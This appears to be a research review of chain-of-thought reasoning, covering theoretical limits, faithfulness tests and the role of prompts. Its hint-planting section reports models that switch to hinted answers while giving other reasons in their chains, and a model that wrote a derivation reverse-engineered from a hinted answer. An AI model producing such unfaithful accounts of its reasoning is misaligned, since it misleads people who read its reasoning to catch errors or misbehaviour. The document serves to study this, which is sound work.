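
He, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *Ceiling of a Task*, measured how far a single pass can go. They used only the 60 permutations of five objects that consist of an even number of swaps, so a guess is right 1.7% of the time. Four-layer models that wrote every running product were 100% accurate on lists of up to 128 permutations. When the researchers replaced the chain with filler, random tokens or a fixed template, accuracy fell to between 1.5% and 1.9%. Models trained without a chain, but with the correct running product as a target at every position, could follow the list only to a certain point:

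| Layers | Permutations followed in one pass |
|---|---|
| 2 | about 8 |
| 4 | about 30 |
| 8 | about 110 |

Doubling the number of layers moved this point almost four times as far away, so the layers probably combine some permutations in parallel. But with the number of layers fixed, the point stayed about the same however long the list was.

He and colleagues also trained models to write only some of the running products, such as every second or every fourth one, but all of these models stayed at chance. Training probably didn't find weights that could follow several permutations at a time without a target at every position. Limited depth alone can't explain the failure, at least for small gaps, because a four-layer model can follow about 30 permutations in one pass when it gets those targets.

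### Fewer steps, or none in words

Long chains take a lot of compute, so researchers have asked how short they can be. *Lower Bounds for Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in Hard-Attention Transformers* (Amiri, Huang and colleagues, 2025) proves lower bounds on chain length that don't depend on any unproved conjecture. The bounds apply to transformers in which each attention head attends to exactly one position. To find whether a string of N bits contains an odd or even number of ones, such a model needs a chain whose length is at least proportional to N. The obvious method, which writes "odd" or "even" after each bit, therefore gives the shortest possible chain up to a constant factor.

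The proof fixes some of the input bits so that the attention heads attend to them. Each written token then depends on only a few of the remaining bits. If the chain is much shorter than the input, fixing those few bits as well determines the model's answer and still leaves many bits free. Flipping any free bit would change the correct answer but not the model's, so the model must be wrong on some inputs.

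The same method gives linear bounds for multiplying two N-digit binary numbers and for finding the median of N numbers. For deciding whether a path connects two points in a network, the bound is |E| log |V|, where |E| is the number of links and |V| is the number of points. There are chains that nearly meet each of these bounds. For multiplication, the school method takes about N² steps, but Amiri and colleagues found a method that takes about N log N.

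Ordinary transformers trained on the odd-or-even task could leave out up to about two steps in three and still succeed. That is consistent with the theory, since a third of N is still proportional to N. The bounds cover the worst case and one idealised kind of attention. It is an open question whether another kind of attention would allow much shorter chains that a model could learn.

Li, Svete and colleagues (2026), in *Efficiently Representing Algorithms with Chain-of-Thought Transformers*, proved that a transformer can run an ordinary program of t instructions on an input of length n by writing about t log²(n + t) tokens. Earlier proofs needed about t² tokens because they went through Turing machines, which have to move step by step to the memory they need, whereas a normal computer can jump straight there. For a million instructions, ignoring constant factors, that is roughly 400 million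 tokens instead of a trillion. The new construction requires the model's width to grow slowly with the length of the input. For models of fixed width, the proof requires either an extra recurrent layer or steps that are lists of numbers instead of tokens.

Looped transformers pass their internal states back to the first layer instead of writing tokens. Xu and Sato (2025) showed in *A Formal Comparison Between Chain of Thought and Latent Thought* that the number of loops needs to match the depth of a calculation, while the number of written steps matches its size. Combining 1,024 shuffles in pairs, for example, takes ten loops or about a thousand tokens. But each loop reprocesses the whole text, and their construction uses a model whose size grows with the calculation.

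Xu and Sato proved that, for inputs of length n, a looped model can use log n loops to solve every problem in TC1, a class like TC0 but with logarithmic depth. A model that instead writes log n tokens can solve only problems in TC0. Written steps have an advantage when the model picks tokens at random, because it can then reliably estimate the number of solutions to certain problems, even where a looped model that always gives the same output can't feasibly count them exactly.

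### From possible weights to working models

The constructions prove that suitable weights exist, but Merrill and Sabharwal warn that this doesn't mean a transformer can learn to use intermediate steps effectively. The experiments on small models show that training can find such weights for some tasks, but the researchers trained those models on correct chains.

A test by He and colleagues shows that training can fail to find a solution that exists. They combined even permutations of four objects with addition modulo 5, a problem that a constant-depth circuit can solve at every length. On lists of 128 items, models that answered immediately were right a quarter of the time. A model would get the same score by working out the part that depends only on counting and guessing the rest.

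Reinforcement learning rewards the final answer, so a model can earn the reward in several ways. *Outcome-Based RL Provably Leads Transformers to Reason* studies the task of following a chain of links. A one-layer transformer can solve it by writing one link after another, but long, wandering outputs can also earn high rewards. According to the paper's subtitle, training leads to reasoning "only with the right data".

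These proofs don't explain why a particular prompt makes a model write useful steps, a question Feng and colleagues explicitly left open. They also don't guarantee that a large pretrained model will use its steps as a construction does. He and colleagues gave Alibaba's Qwen3 models the problem of even permutations, worded as a series of rotations of an object. The prompt included a table of the result of every rotation from every orientation, so a model only had to look up one entry after another. With its full chain of thought, the 32-billion-parameter version was right 62% of the time for four rotations and 29% for eight. For more than eight, no model scored above 7.5%. Without a chain, or with filler in its place, none scored above 3% at any length.

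The steps clearly helped, but the models fell far short of what the theorems allow. He and colleagues link the decline to their theorem that chains must grow with the input. That can't be the whole explanation, because the models also failed when they were free to finish their chains, and twelve lookups don't require a long chain. Large models can make mistakes when looking up table entries or lose their place in the list, neither of which happens in a mathematical construction.

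### Whose computation it is

When a model does follow the cups by writing the orders, it does the extra serial computation itself, because the same weights produce every token. Between passes, a simple program appends the token and runs the model again, regardless of whether the token is right. It doesn't choose the next shuffle or work out the shuffle's effect. In the parser run of the modulo-11 problem, the program connected the passes, but here the model connects them by writing and reading its own text, which serves only as memory.

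Another theorem by He and colleagues rules out the possibility that the chain could have come from a fixed number of passes. They compare a model with any constant-depth process that tries to imitate its chains:

model's accuracy − best accuracy at constant depth ≤ imitation error.

For long lists of even permutations, the best accuracy at constant depth is close to 1/60, assuming a slightly stronger form of TC0 ≠ NC1. So if a model always answers correctly and always writes the same chain for a given list, the imitator must get the chain wrong at least about 98% of the time. To always answer correctly, the model must write tokens that build on earlier ones, over a number of rounds that grows with the length of the list.

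This attribution covers the calculation when the models run, but it doesn't settle who came up with the method. In the experiments on cups and arithmetic, researchers decided what the models should write at each step and trained them on examples in that format. The trained models then carried out the steps without help, but people had already worked out how to divide the problem.

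## Whether the answer depends on the written steps

A four-layer transformer has to write down the order of the cups when the list has more than about thirty shuffles, but most questions people ask a language model are less demanding. When Llama 2 70B writes "7×5−9=2−9=4" for the modulo-11 problem, its 80 layers may already have computed the 4 while reading the question. In that case, the written steps didn't produce the answer. The steps look the same either way, so researchers alter them and see whether the answer changes.

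### Cutting, corrupting and rewording the chain

In *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, Lanham, Chen and colleagues (2023) designed several tests still in use. They had a 175-billion-parameter assistant model write chains of thought for eight sets of multiple-choice questions, and then altered the chains.

One test is to cut the chain short and make the model answer immediately. In the modulo-11 problem, the model would get its own text up to "7×5−9=". If it still answers 4, it didn't need to write the rest.

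Another test inserts an error into the written steps and lets the model continue. If someone changes the 7 to an 8, a model that relies on its text will answer 9, while a model whose answer was already determined will still answer 4. In one of the real questions, 30% of a fictional people own a television and 24% of those own at least four. The model had correctly multiplied the two to get 7.2%. After the researchers changed 24% to 20% in its chain, it calculated 6%, which wasn't among the options, and chose 4.67%, although the correct 7.2% was closer.

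Lanham and colleagues scored each test by plotting how often the model gave its original answer against the point where they cut or corrupted the chain, then taking the area above the curve. A score of 0 means that cutting or corrupting the chain never changed the answer.

| Questions | Accuracy without a chain | Accuracy with a chain | Truncation score | Error score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AQuA (algebra) | 28% | 43% | 0.44 | 0.52 |
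| LogiQA (logic) | 42% | 43% | 0.26 | 0.31 |
| MMLU (exam questions) | 68% | 71% | 0.12 | 0.21 |
| HellaSwag (text completion) | 71% | 66% | 0.12 | 0.23 |
| TruthfulQA (misconceptions) | 59% | 63% | 0.11 | 0.20 |
| OpenBookQA (school science) | 82% | 84% | 0.07 | 0.15 |
| ARC Challenge (school science) | 88% | 90% | 0.05 | 0.11 |
| ARC Easy (school science) | 96% | 96% | 0.02 | 0.07 |

The chain changed fewer than 10% of the answers on the three sets of science questions and more than 60% on algebra. Apart from TruthfulQA, the truncation scores fall steadily as the model's accuracy without a chain rises. They are much less closely related to how much the chain improves accuracy. A model's answers can depend on its written steps without becoming more accurate. On LogiQA the answers depended heavily on the text, but accuracy rose by only one point, and on HellaSwag the chain lowered accuracy.

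For the third test, a language model reworded the beginning of each chain without seeing the question. Accuracy hardly changed, so the useful information was probably in the meaning of the steps and not in a code hidden in their wording. The researchers reworded only the beginnings because the last sentences usually state the answer. For the same reason, when a chain is truncated, losing a late sentence can change the result simply because that sentence contained the conclusion.

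A multiple-choice answer either changes or it doesn't, but the model's confidence can shift by degrees. *LIFT* (2025) therefore measures truncation with probabilities:

score of step i = log p(answer | question, whole chain) − log p(answer | question, steps before i).

If the answer has a probability of 0.9 after the whole chain and 0.3 after the shortened one, the score is log 3, or about 1.1.

None of these tests is conclusive. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability*, point out that a model can often reach the same answer in several ways. Deleting "144 = 12 × 12" from a chain about the square root of 144 doesn't change the answer if the model also remembers the result. An unchanged answer shows that the step wasn't necessary, but the model may still have used it in the original run. An answer can also change just because the edited chain is unlike anything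 the model would write.

### Planting a hint

Another kind of test checks whether the chain of thought includes what influenced the answer. A researcher gives the model a multiple-choice question, then repeats it with a hint that points to a wrong option. Whenever the model switches to that option, the researcher looks for a mention of the hint in the chain.

In 2023 Turpin and colleagues tried this on GPT-3.5 and Claude 1.0. In one version they arranged the options so that the correct one always had the same letter. The models often followed the pattern but gave other reasons for the answer in their chains of thought. According to Barez and colleagues, accuracy fell by as much as 36% and the explanations never mentioned the pattern.

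Chen and colleagues repeated the experiment on reasoning models in 2025, using six kinds of hint. Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged the hints that had changed its answer 25% of the time, and DeepSeek-R1 did so 39% of the time. Those rates are low, but Chua and Evans (2025), in *Are DeepSeek R1 And Other Reasoning Models More Faithful?*, found that reasoning models mention such cues significantly more often than models without reasoning training. In their tests, DeepSeek-R1 did so 59% of the time, compared with 7% for DeepSeek-V3.

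*Lie to Me* (Young, 2026), the largest of the newer replications, found higher rates of acknowledgment. It tested 12 open-weight reasoning models on 498 questions, again with six kinds of hint. The hints changed 10,276 answers, and the models acknowledged the hint in 69.7% of those cases. The rate ranged from 39.7% for ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale, and model size explained little of the difference. Models most often acknowledged hints that involved breaking rules, such as a leaked answer key (79.4%), and least often acknowledged a claim that they had chosen the hinted answer before (35.5%).

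DeepSeek-R1 scored 74.8% in this study, almost twice its rate in Chen and colleagues' experiment. Young suggests that more explicit hints, changes to the model and a looser standard for acknowledgement could explain the gap. Judging the same outputs by a second method gave 94.8%. The result of a hint test therefore depends a good deal on how the hint is worded and how the outputs are judged.

Failing to mention a hint also doesn't make a chain idle. Zaman and Srivastava (2025), in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, separated two ways in which a hint can affect an answer. The model can take it directly from the question, or the hint can change the chain, which then changes the answer. Let p be the probability of the hinted answer. The old chain is the one the model wrote without the hint, and the new chain is the one it wrote with the hint but without mentioning it. Then

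direct effect = p(hinted question, old chain) − p(plain question, old chain)

indirect effect = p(plain question, new chain) − p(plain question, old chain).

Suppose the hinted answer starts with a probability of 10%. Adding the hint to the question raises it to 30%, and pasting the new chain after the plain question raises it to 40%. The direct effect is 20 percentage points and the indirect effect is 30, so much of the hint's influence came through the chain, even though the chain doesn't mention the hint.

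Zaman and Srivastava measured these effects in three models with 3 to 8 billion parameters. When the hint was a professor's opinion, the indirect effect was reliably different from zero for every model and every set of questions. The size of the indirect effect relative to the direct effect varied. A hint that gave away the answer in the question's metadata mostly acted directly, while a subtle visual mark mostly acted through the chain. So a chain can help produce the answer and still be a poor account of why the model gave it. Whether the chain helps produce the answer matters more for dividing credit, but someone who reads chains to catch misbehaviour also needs them to be accurate accounts.

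### Answering sub-questions separately

If a model writes all its steps in one text, the original question stays in its context throughout, and the model can fit the steps to an answer it was already likely to give. Radhakrishnan, Nguyen and colleagues tried to prevent this in *Question Decomposition Improves the Faithfulness of Model-Generated Reasoning* (2023). For example, when asked whether the cartoon dog Scooby-Doo could fit in a kangaroo's pouch, the model broke the question into sub-questions, such as how big a Great Dane is and how big a pouch is. It answered each one in a separate context that contained neither the original question nor the other sub-questions. In a final call, it received the original question and all the sub-answers.

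They compared this method with an ordinary chain of thought and with a version in which the model wrote the sub-questions and sub-answers in one continuous text. They used an early version of Claude and 1,200 questions from four sets.

| Measure | Chain of thought | Sub-questions in one text | Sub-questions in separate contexts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 86.0% | 85.6% | 81.8% |
| Truncation score (0 to 100) | 10.8 | 11.7 | 20.5 |
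| Answers changed by an inserted error | 9.6% | 28.7% | 33.6% |
| Accuracy lost when the user suggests a wrong answer | 21.3 points | 29.1 points | 9.2 points |

With separate contexts, the answers depended more on the written steps by every measure, but accuracy fell by 4.2 points. The drop was probably due partly to sub-questions that didn't make sense on their own. Accuracy was still higher than the 79.7% achieved by a prompt with worked examples but no reasoning.

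The middle column shows that separate contexts explain only part of the improvement. Most of the increase in sensitivity to errors appeared once the model wrote questions and answers instead of free prose. The separate contexts account for nearly all the improvement in the truncation score and for the resistance to a user's suggestion. A sub-prompt about kangaroo pouches doesn't contain the user's opinion, so the model can't adjust its sub-answer to match it. The scaffold achieves this by withholding information, and the model's abilities are the same in all three columns.

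### Training on the wrong steps

If the content of the steps matters, training a model on irrelevant steps should make it perform worse. Valmeekam, Palod and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Beyond Semantics* with mazes on a 30×30 grid. The A* search algorithm solved each maze and logged the squares it considered, along with their costs. The researchers trained transformers of about 380 million parameters from scratch on 500,000 mazes. Some models learned to write only the path, and others learned to write the correct log and then the path. A third group trained on shuffled data, which paired each maze with its correct path but a different maze's log.

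On new mazes of the same type, the models that wrote only the path solved 10.0%. Those trained on correct logs solved 79.9%, and those trained on swapped logs solved 83.3%, although none of their logs was valid for its maze. A second experiment used another type of maze and tested the models on cave-like layouts that they hadn't seen in training. Models trained on swapped logs solved 95.4% of these, compared with 62.1% for those trained on correct logs. Mixing a few swapped logs into the correct ones lowered accuracy, which then recovered as the share of swapped logs rose. Valmeekam and colleagues concluded that consistent traces help more than meaningful ones. The irrelevant logs may also have acted like filler tokens, giving the model more positions in which to work on the maze.

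These small models had learned a single puzzle with a vocabulary of 944 tokens, so findings about their traces may not apply to a large model that learned to reason from human text. Valmeekam and colleagues report broadly similar results after fine-tuning Qwen3 8B, a pretrained model about twenty times as large, but they acknowledge that its unknown earlier training complicates the comparison. The task still involved mazes, so this experiment addresses the concern about model size better than the concern about the narrow task.

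*Correct Answers, Invalid Traces* (2026) repeated the experiment with synthetic school mathematics. A model trained on swapped traces still solved 82% of problems like those in its training data, but models trained on correct traces did far better on problems that needed more steps. This is consistent with the maze results, because the unfamiliar mazes differed in layout, whereas the unfamiliar mathematics problems needed longer reasoning. Meaningful steps seem to matter most when a problem requires longer reasoning than the model saw in training.

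Even in the correctly trained models, the share of correct answers that followed an invalid trace rose from 0.5% at 15 operations to 31.6% at 23. Half of the invalid traces at 23 operations passed every format and arithmetic check. These figures don't measure how much the answer depends on the trace, since an invalid trace can still influence the answer. But they show that a correct answer and a plausible chain are not enough to conclude that the model solved the problem the way it wrote down.

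### Evidence from inside the models

Some studies test which parts of a chain matter most. *Revisiting Complete Reasoning Traces for Post-Training* (2026) replaced the beginning, middle or end of a trace with text from a model without the later reasoning training. Replacing the beginning or end reduced the model's confidence in the original answer, but replacing the middle did not. The ending probably matters partly because it states the conclusion. A truncation test would not show that the middle has less effect, because it always removes the ending too.

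Other studies trace the internal computation directly. Barez and colleagues describe an experiment by Lindsey and colleagues in which a trigonometry question came with the hint that the answer was 4. The model wrote what looked like a derivation that reached 4 by way of the value 0.8. Its internal activity showed that it had chosen 0.8 by working backwards from the hinted answer.

A chain can also accurately describe knowledge the model uses, even if the answer doesn't depend on writing the steps out. Zaman and Srivastava used a method that trains a model to forget one written step at a time and then has it answer with no chain. In Llama 3.2 3B, at least half of the chains they could test contained a step that changed the answer once the model had forgotten it. In those cases, the model was using the knowledge in its layers whether or not it wrote the step down.

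Some models replace written steps with "latent tokens", which are internal states fed back into the first layer. COCONUT is one method of training such models. Latent tokens leave no text to read, so it is even more important to test whether the answer depends on them. Zhang, Tang and colleagues (2025) tested whether trained models use them in *Do Latent Tokens Think?*. They gave each of four models, with 7 or 8 billion parameters, the written chain or the latent tokens from a different MMLU question than the one it was answering.

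| Model | Written chain: accuracy before → after swap | Latent tokens: accuracy before → after swap |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 62.8% → 43.4% | 60.9% → 61.0% |
| Llama 2 7B | 75.2% → 25.3% | 39.7% → 40.6% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 75.2% → 37.3% | 71.3% → 69.9% |
| Falcon 3 7B | 70.5% → 23.7% | 74.4% → 71.0% |

Swapping the latent tokens made almost no difference to accuracy, so the models were answering without them. Swapping the written chains greatly reduced accuracy. Two of the models fell to about 25%, the score for guessing among four options, as they would if they copied the conclusion of the wrong chain. This doesn't show that the models needed a chain for these questions, because a model that can answer without its own chain can still be misled by a different one. On MMLU, the model in Lanham and colleagues' study usually gave the same answer after they cut its chain short.

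The result for latent tokens is also limited because MMLU mostly tests knowledge, which a model can often recall in one pass. When Zhang and colleagues reproduced the original COCONUT results with a small model, latent tokens beat written chains by 96.3% to 77.7% on ProsQA, a test that requires planning. They didn't repeat the swap on ProsQA, where the tokens are more likely to help.

### When the text has to carry the result

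Most of this evidence suggests that an answer depends more on the written steps when the task requires more serial steps than the model can complete in one pass. A weak model may therefore need the written steps to reach its answer, while a strong model can write the same steps without relying on them.

Lanham and colleagues came closest to testing this directly. They asked models of different sizes to add 2, 4, 8 or 16 numbers and compared the answers with and without a chain of thought. The chain changed more answers when the sums were harder, and fewer when the model was larger. On seven of the eight sets of multiple-choice questions, it also changed more answers from a 13-billion-parameter model than from the 175-billion-parameter one. On most sets, though, models with fewer than 13 billion parameters depended on their chains less and gained little or no accuracy from them, because a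 model has to be able to write useful steps before it can rely on them.

Nested sentences show a similar pattern. *The Dog the Cat Chased Stumped the Model* (2025) asked models questions about sentences of increasing complexity. On easy questions about implausible sentences, where common sense can't help, Claude's accuracy without reasoning fell from 95.4% at the lowest level of complexity to 43.0% at the sixth. Reasoning added 48.9 points at that level, but only 13.7 points for plausible sentences, in which Claude could often guess who did what. Gemini and DeepSeek, however, gained more from reasoning on plausible sentences than on implausible ones.

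The mazes fit this rule less well. Finding a path across a large grid seems to need many steps, yet the swapped logs worked as well as the correct ones. The rule holds only if the model solved the mazes largely in parallel, which nobody has shown. Radhakrishnan and colleagues' results also complicate the rule, because the same model depended more on its text when the scaffold rearranged the same questions. Serial depth is one cause of dependence, along with the format of the text and the information available to the model.

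If a task needs more sequential steps than the model can do in one pass, a model that reliably solves it must be using what it writes. If the steps do fit in one pass, the model may use the text, ignore it or be misled by it. Most of these studies vary overall difficulty rather than the number of steps that must be done in sequence. For example, adding 16 numbers in pairs takes only four rounds, so a longer sum mainly adds work that can be done in parallel.

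He and colleagues' experiments with permutations isolate the effect of depth much better. On a list of 60 permutations, their four-layer model would need to write out the intermediate orders, but their eight-layer model would not, because it could follow about 110 permutations in a single pass. This would be true even if both models wrote the same text. Nobody knows the corresponding limit for a large pretrained model in advance, but asking the same question without a chain gives a first estimate. In Lanham and colleagues' study, the share of answers that changed when the chain was removed predicted the results of the more elaborate tests well.

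## What the prompt's examples and instructions supply

Researchers cut or corrupt a chain of thought to find out how much the answer depends on text the model wrote. The prompt is text that someone else wrote, and it can help in three ways. It can trigger a procedure the model already has, show what form an answer should take, or hand over the procedure itself. For the modulo-11 problem, prompts of each kind might look like this:

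| What the prompt supplies | Sample prompt |
|---|---|
| A trigger | (3+4)×5−9 modulo 11? Let's think step by step. |
| A form | 8−2×3 modulo 11? 2×3=6, 8−6=2. The answer is 2. (3+4)×5−9 modulo 11? |
| A procedure | Find the leftmost operation that is ready to compute and replace it with its result. While the result is above 10, subtract 11. While it is below 0, add 11. Repeat until one number is left. (3+4)×5−9 modulo 11? |

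The last prompt is the rule from the parser run, written out in words. If a model can solve the problem only with that prompt, whoever wrote it deserves much more of the credit than someone who typed "Let's think step by step" would.

Worked examples usually show a form and part of a procedure together, so researchers change one feature at a time to see which matters. The experiments below on triggers, invalid examples and written-out procedures all used older models, from 2022 to 2024.

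### A phrase with no arithmetic in it

Kojima, Gu and colleagues (2022), in *Large Language Models are Zero-Shot Reasoners*, added "Let's think step by step" after each question and had the model write a response. In a second call, they gave the model its own text back, followed by "Therefore, the answer (arabic numerals) is", to get a number. They used a version of GPT-3 that OpenAI had trained to follow instructions. Its accuracy rose from 17.7% to 78.7% on MultiArith, a set of multi-step word problems, and from 10.4% to 40.7% on GSM8K.

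With the eight worked examples from Wei and colleagues, the same model reached 93.0% and 48.7%. The phrase alone therefore gave about four-fifths of the improvement on each set. With eight examples that had answers but no steps, the model reached only 33.8% and 15.6%.

Kojima and colleagues also tried 16 different phrases on MultiArith. The nine that encouraged reasoning scored between 45.7% and 78.7%. "Don't think. Just feel." scored 18.8% and "Abrakadabra!" 15.5%, about the same as no phrase. None of these phrases explains how to solve a word problem, so the model must already have had a method. But with the trigger, accuracy on one set of common-sense questions fell from 68.8% to 64.6%, and small models gained little.

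Wang and Zhou (2024), in *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning without Prompting*, got chains of thought without a phrase in the prompt asking for them. Language models are often run by picking the most likely token at every step. Wang and Zhou instead started a separate answer from each of the ten most likely first tokens, then picked the most likely token at every later step. One question asked for the price of 16 glasses when a glass costs $5 but every second one costs only 60% of that. Starting from the most likely token, Google's PaLM 2 answered $60, which is wrong. The answer that started from the tenth most likely token began "We can calculate" and reached the correct total of $64.

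To choose among the ten attempts, they measured how confident the model was in each answer:

confidence = average over the answer's tokens of (probability of the most likely token − probability of the second most likely).

The $60 answer had a confidence score of 0.029, and the $64 answer had a score of 0.994. Choosing the most confident attempt raised accuracy on GSM8K from 34.8% to 63.2%, compared with 75.1% for the prompt "Let's think step by step". A majority vote over ten ordinary random attempts reached only 40.6%, so most of the gain didn't come from the extra attempts. The model could already reason in steps but rarely started that way. The decoding program contributed by forcing different openings and selecting the most confident attempt.

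This method worked less well on longer artificial tasks. When the model had to follow a coin through four possible flips, it was right 55% of the time, barely better than guessing. Wang and Zhou think worked examples do more to teach the model how to solve such tasks.

### Worked examples with invalid reasoning

In *Towards Understanding Chain-of-Thought Prompting*, Wang, Min and colleagues (2022) tested whether the reasoning in worked examples has to be right. In one example, Leah has 32 chocolates, her sister has 42, and they eat 35. The valid solution adds 32 and 42 to get 74, then subtracts 35 to get 39. The invalid version subtracts 32 from 42 to get 10, adds 35 to get 45, then subtracts 6, which is not in the problem, to get 39.

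They rewrote all the examples in the prompt this way and tested an instruction-trained GPT-3 on 800 GSM8K problems. In other tests, they scrambled the order of the valid steps or replaced them with steps about other people and numbers.

| Examples in the prompt | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Answers only | 15.4% |
| Valid steps | 48.5% |
| Invalid steps | 39.5% |
| Valid steps, scrambled | 23.1% |
| Steps about something else | 11.0% |

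Examples with invalid reasoning produced about 73% of the gain that valid examples did. Wang and colleagues report 80–90%, but that is a share of the total score, which includes problems the model could solve without any example steps.

When the model got the right answer after invalid examples, its own steps were almost always valid, so it can't have copied that reasoning from the prompt. It seems to have picked up that an answer should consist of steps in a sensible order that use the numbers in the question. After the irrelevant examples, it wrote irrelevant steps in 15 of the 20 answers the researchers checked.

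The invalid examples could still teach the model something, however. In the chocolate example, every equation and the final answer are correct. The nine-point loss suggests that valid reasoning helped somewhat, but this benefit seems to have shrunk for stronger models. *Can ChatGPT Defend its Belief in Truth?* (2023) reused the invalid GSM8K examples with ChatGPT and GPT-4 and found that their scores barely changed.

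Kojima and colleagues found more evidence that form matters when they prompted a model with worked examples from multiple-choice common-sense questions. These examples raised accuracy on multiple-choice algebra questions from 22.4% to 31.9%, more than half the gain from proper algebra examples. On MultiArith, where the answer is a number, they raised accuracy only from 17.7% to 27.0%, while proper examples raised it to nearly 90%.

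### Handing over the procedure

Long addition gave the opposite result. In *Teaching Algorithmic Reasoning via In-context Learning*, Zhou, Nova and colleagues (2022) argued that ordinary worked examples leave the rules too vague. In 182+376, for example, the carries from right to left are 0, 1 and 0. A reader who didn't know addition might decide that the carry is 1 whenever exactly one of the two digits is odd, which fits all three columns.

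Their "algorithmic prompt" removes that ambiguity. It copies out the digits that remain at each step, adds the last pair, and writes an explicit equation for the carry. They gave OpenAI's Codex model three such examples, with answers of at most five digits, and tested it on much longer sums. They wrote similar prompts for other tasks:

| Task | Algorithmic prompt | Best other prompt or published result |
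|---|---|---|
| Addition, 19-digit answers | 90.5% | 9.5% |
| Subtraction, 14-digit answers | 65.6% | 16.7% |
| Multiplication, 7-digit answers | 79.7% | 5.5% |
| Odd or even number of ones, 20 bits | 95.0% | 50.0% |

Next they put errors into the addition examples. Errors in a few of the steps reduced accuracy only slightly, but the same kind of error in every step cut it to nearly zero. The model was following the prompt's procedure, including its mistakes.

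The two studies with faulty examples are compatible. The model that solved word problems after invalid examples already had a method for solving them, so it needed the examples only to show the form of a solution. Codex had no reliable method for adding 19-digit numbers and had to take one from the prompt. Such detailed instructions can also interfere with other reasoning. When Zhou and colleagues put the addition procedure inside examples of word problems, the model became worse at working out what to add.

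In *Chain of Thoughtlessness?*, Stechly, Valmeekam and Kambhampati (2024) compared several kinds of prompt on Blocksworld, a planning puzzle about rearranging blocks. They used 261 easy problems in which every block starts on the table and the goal is a single stack in a given order. The worked examples had 2 or 3 blocks, and the test problems had 3 to 20.

| Prompt | GPT-4 | GPT-4 Turbo | Claude 3 Opus |
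|---|---|---|---|
| Problem only | 3.8% | 19.1% | 10.0% |
| "Let's think step by step" | 5.0% | 21.0% | 10.3% |
| Examples that justify each move | 6.9% | 15.3% | 4.6% |
| Examples of a method for any Blocksworld problem | 51.3% | 37.1% | 37.1% |
| Examples of a method for single stacks only | 59.3% | 40.6% | 24.5% |

The trigger made almost no difference here, and neither did examples that explained why each move was allowed and what it led to. Such examples show the form of a good plan but not how to find one. Accuracy rose only when the examples included a method for finding one.

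Stechly and colleagues concluded that only the most specific prompt came near GPT-4's best result. Their figures don't quite support this, because the general method helped GPT-4 almost as much and helped Claude 3 Opus more. They showed more firmly that accuracy fell sharply with every prompt as the stacks grew taller than those in the examples. The methods in the prompts work for a stack of any height, so the models had not fully learned them. *LLMs Can Plan Only If We Tell Them* (2025) describes a similar failure, in which models matched the style of worked examples but often got the plan wrong.

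Codex did extend its addition procedure from five digits to 19, possibly because the algorithmic prompt explicitly included everything the next step would need. Leaving out the explicit carry equation lowered accuracy noticeably. But the two studies used different models and tasks, so the comparison is only suggestive.

### Steps without asking

Reasoning models don't need the trigger, because they have been trained to write out steps by default. *Exstill* (2026), a paper on chip design, notes that every frontier model now reasons and that users can set the reasoning effort of some of them. Raising the setting from 25 to 100 on DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash increases its average on eight reasoning benchmarks from 67.1% to 76.3% and uses about 2.5 times as many output tokens. Users still influence how much the model writes, but the people who trained it are now mostly responsible for getting it to reason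 at all.

The change was already visible in smaller models from 2024. Pushkin, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Soft Guidance Starts to Outperform CoT Prompting as LLMs Improve*, tested three of them on GSM8K:

| Model | Question only | "Let's think step by step" | Best result with human-written examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathstral 7B, trained for mathematics | 83.8% | 86.1% | 74.2% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 88.6% | 90.9% | 87.6% |
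| Llama 3.1 8B | 67.3% | 81.4% | 80.3% |

Llama still needed prompting to reason in steps, and either kind of prompt worked. The other two models gained only 2.3 points from the phrase, and human-written examples lowered their scores. Mathstral scored up to 85.5% when given its own correct solutions as examples, so most of the harm seems to have come from imitating someone else's style.

By contrast, Ge, Liu and colleagues (2025) found in *Innate Reasoning is Not Enough* that the phrase or worked examples improved accuracy in 72% of cases across seven reasoning models with 1.5 to 32 billion parameters. On a 2024 mathematics competition, five examples raised the accuracy of the 32-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1 from 10.0% to 43.3%. But some of the scores without prompting are suspiciously low, such as 5.7% on GSM8K for the smallest model. The 32-billion-parameter model's output also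 contained an average of 414 instances of second-guessing per competition problem without examples and fewer than three with them, so the examples may have helped mainly by showing when to stop.

Measuring what the phrase adds has also become harder. Ariel, Hadad and colleagues (2026), in *Spontaneous reasoning reorders language models' gains from chain-of-thought*, found that 16 of 20 published comparisons asked for a direct answer but did nothing to stop the model from writing steps anyway. Their own experiment compared three conditions:

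- They asked the model to think step by step.
- They asked for the final answer only.
- They wrote the opening of the answer themselves and stopped the model after 16 more tokens, which left no room for steps.

Even when told not to show working "under any circumstances", 29 open-weight models gave long answers about a third of the time. The most accurate model in the study was Qwen4-Max, a commercial model tested with its reasoning mode off. On competition mathematics, asking it for steps raised accuracy by 2.7 points over asking for the answer only, but by 16.0 points over forcing it to answer without steps. The request itself added little because the model usually wrote steps anyway, and writing the steps improved accuracy much more.

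Ariel and colleagues connect the two figures with a simple estimate. If w is the share of "answer only" replies that run past 16 tokens, then

gain from asking for steps ≈ (1 − w) × gain over forced answers.

For Qwen4-Max, w was 79%, so the estimate is 0.21 × 16.0 = 3.4 points, close to the measured 2.7. The estimate assumes that long replies are as accurate as replies with requested steps, and that short replies are as accurate as forced answers. It worked well on competition mathematics but failed on questions about Wikipedia passages, where a long reply often contained only a long name.

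The same study shows that the form of an example can still strongly affect a model. When the prompt's examples were five grade-school problems with bare answers, the share of long replies among the open-weight models fell from 43.7% to 4.0%. Accuracy fell by 5.7 points on average, although every answer in the examples was correct. The models copied the short form and stopped writing the steps that helped them.

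### Testing what a prompt contributes

To find out which kind of help a particular prompt gives, we can change its examples and run the same questions again.

1. **Shorten.** Delete the examples but keep the instruction to reason step by step. If accuracy holds, the model needed at most a trigger. If it still holds without the instruction, the model didn't need that either.
2. **Scramble.** Keep the layout and the final answers but make the reasoning invalid. If accuracy survives this but not deletion, the examples were supplying a form.
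3. **Generalise.** Use examples of a broader method, or keep the examples and test larger problems. If the benefit disappears, the prompt works only for problems that closely resemble its examples.

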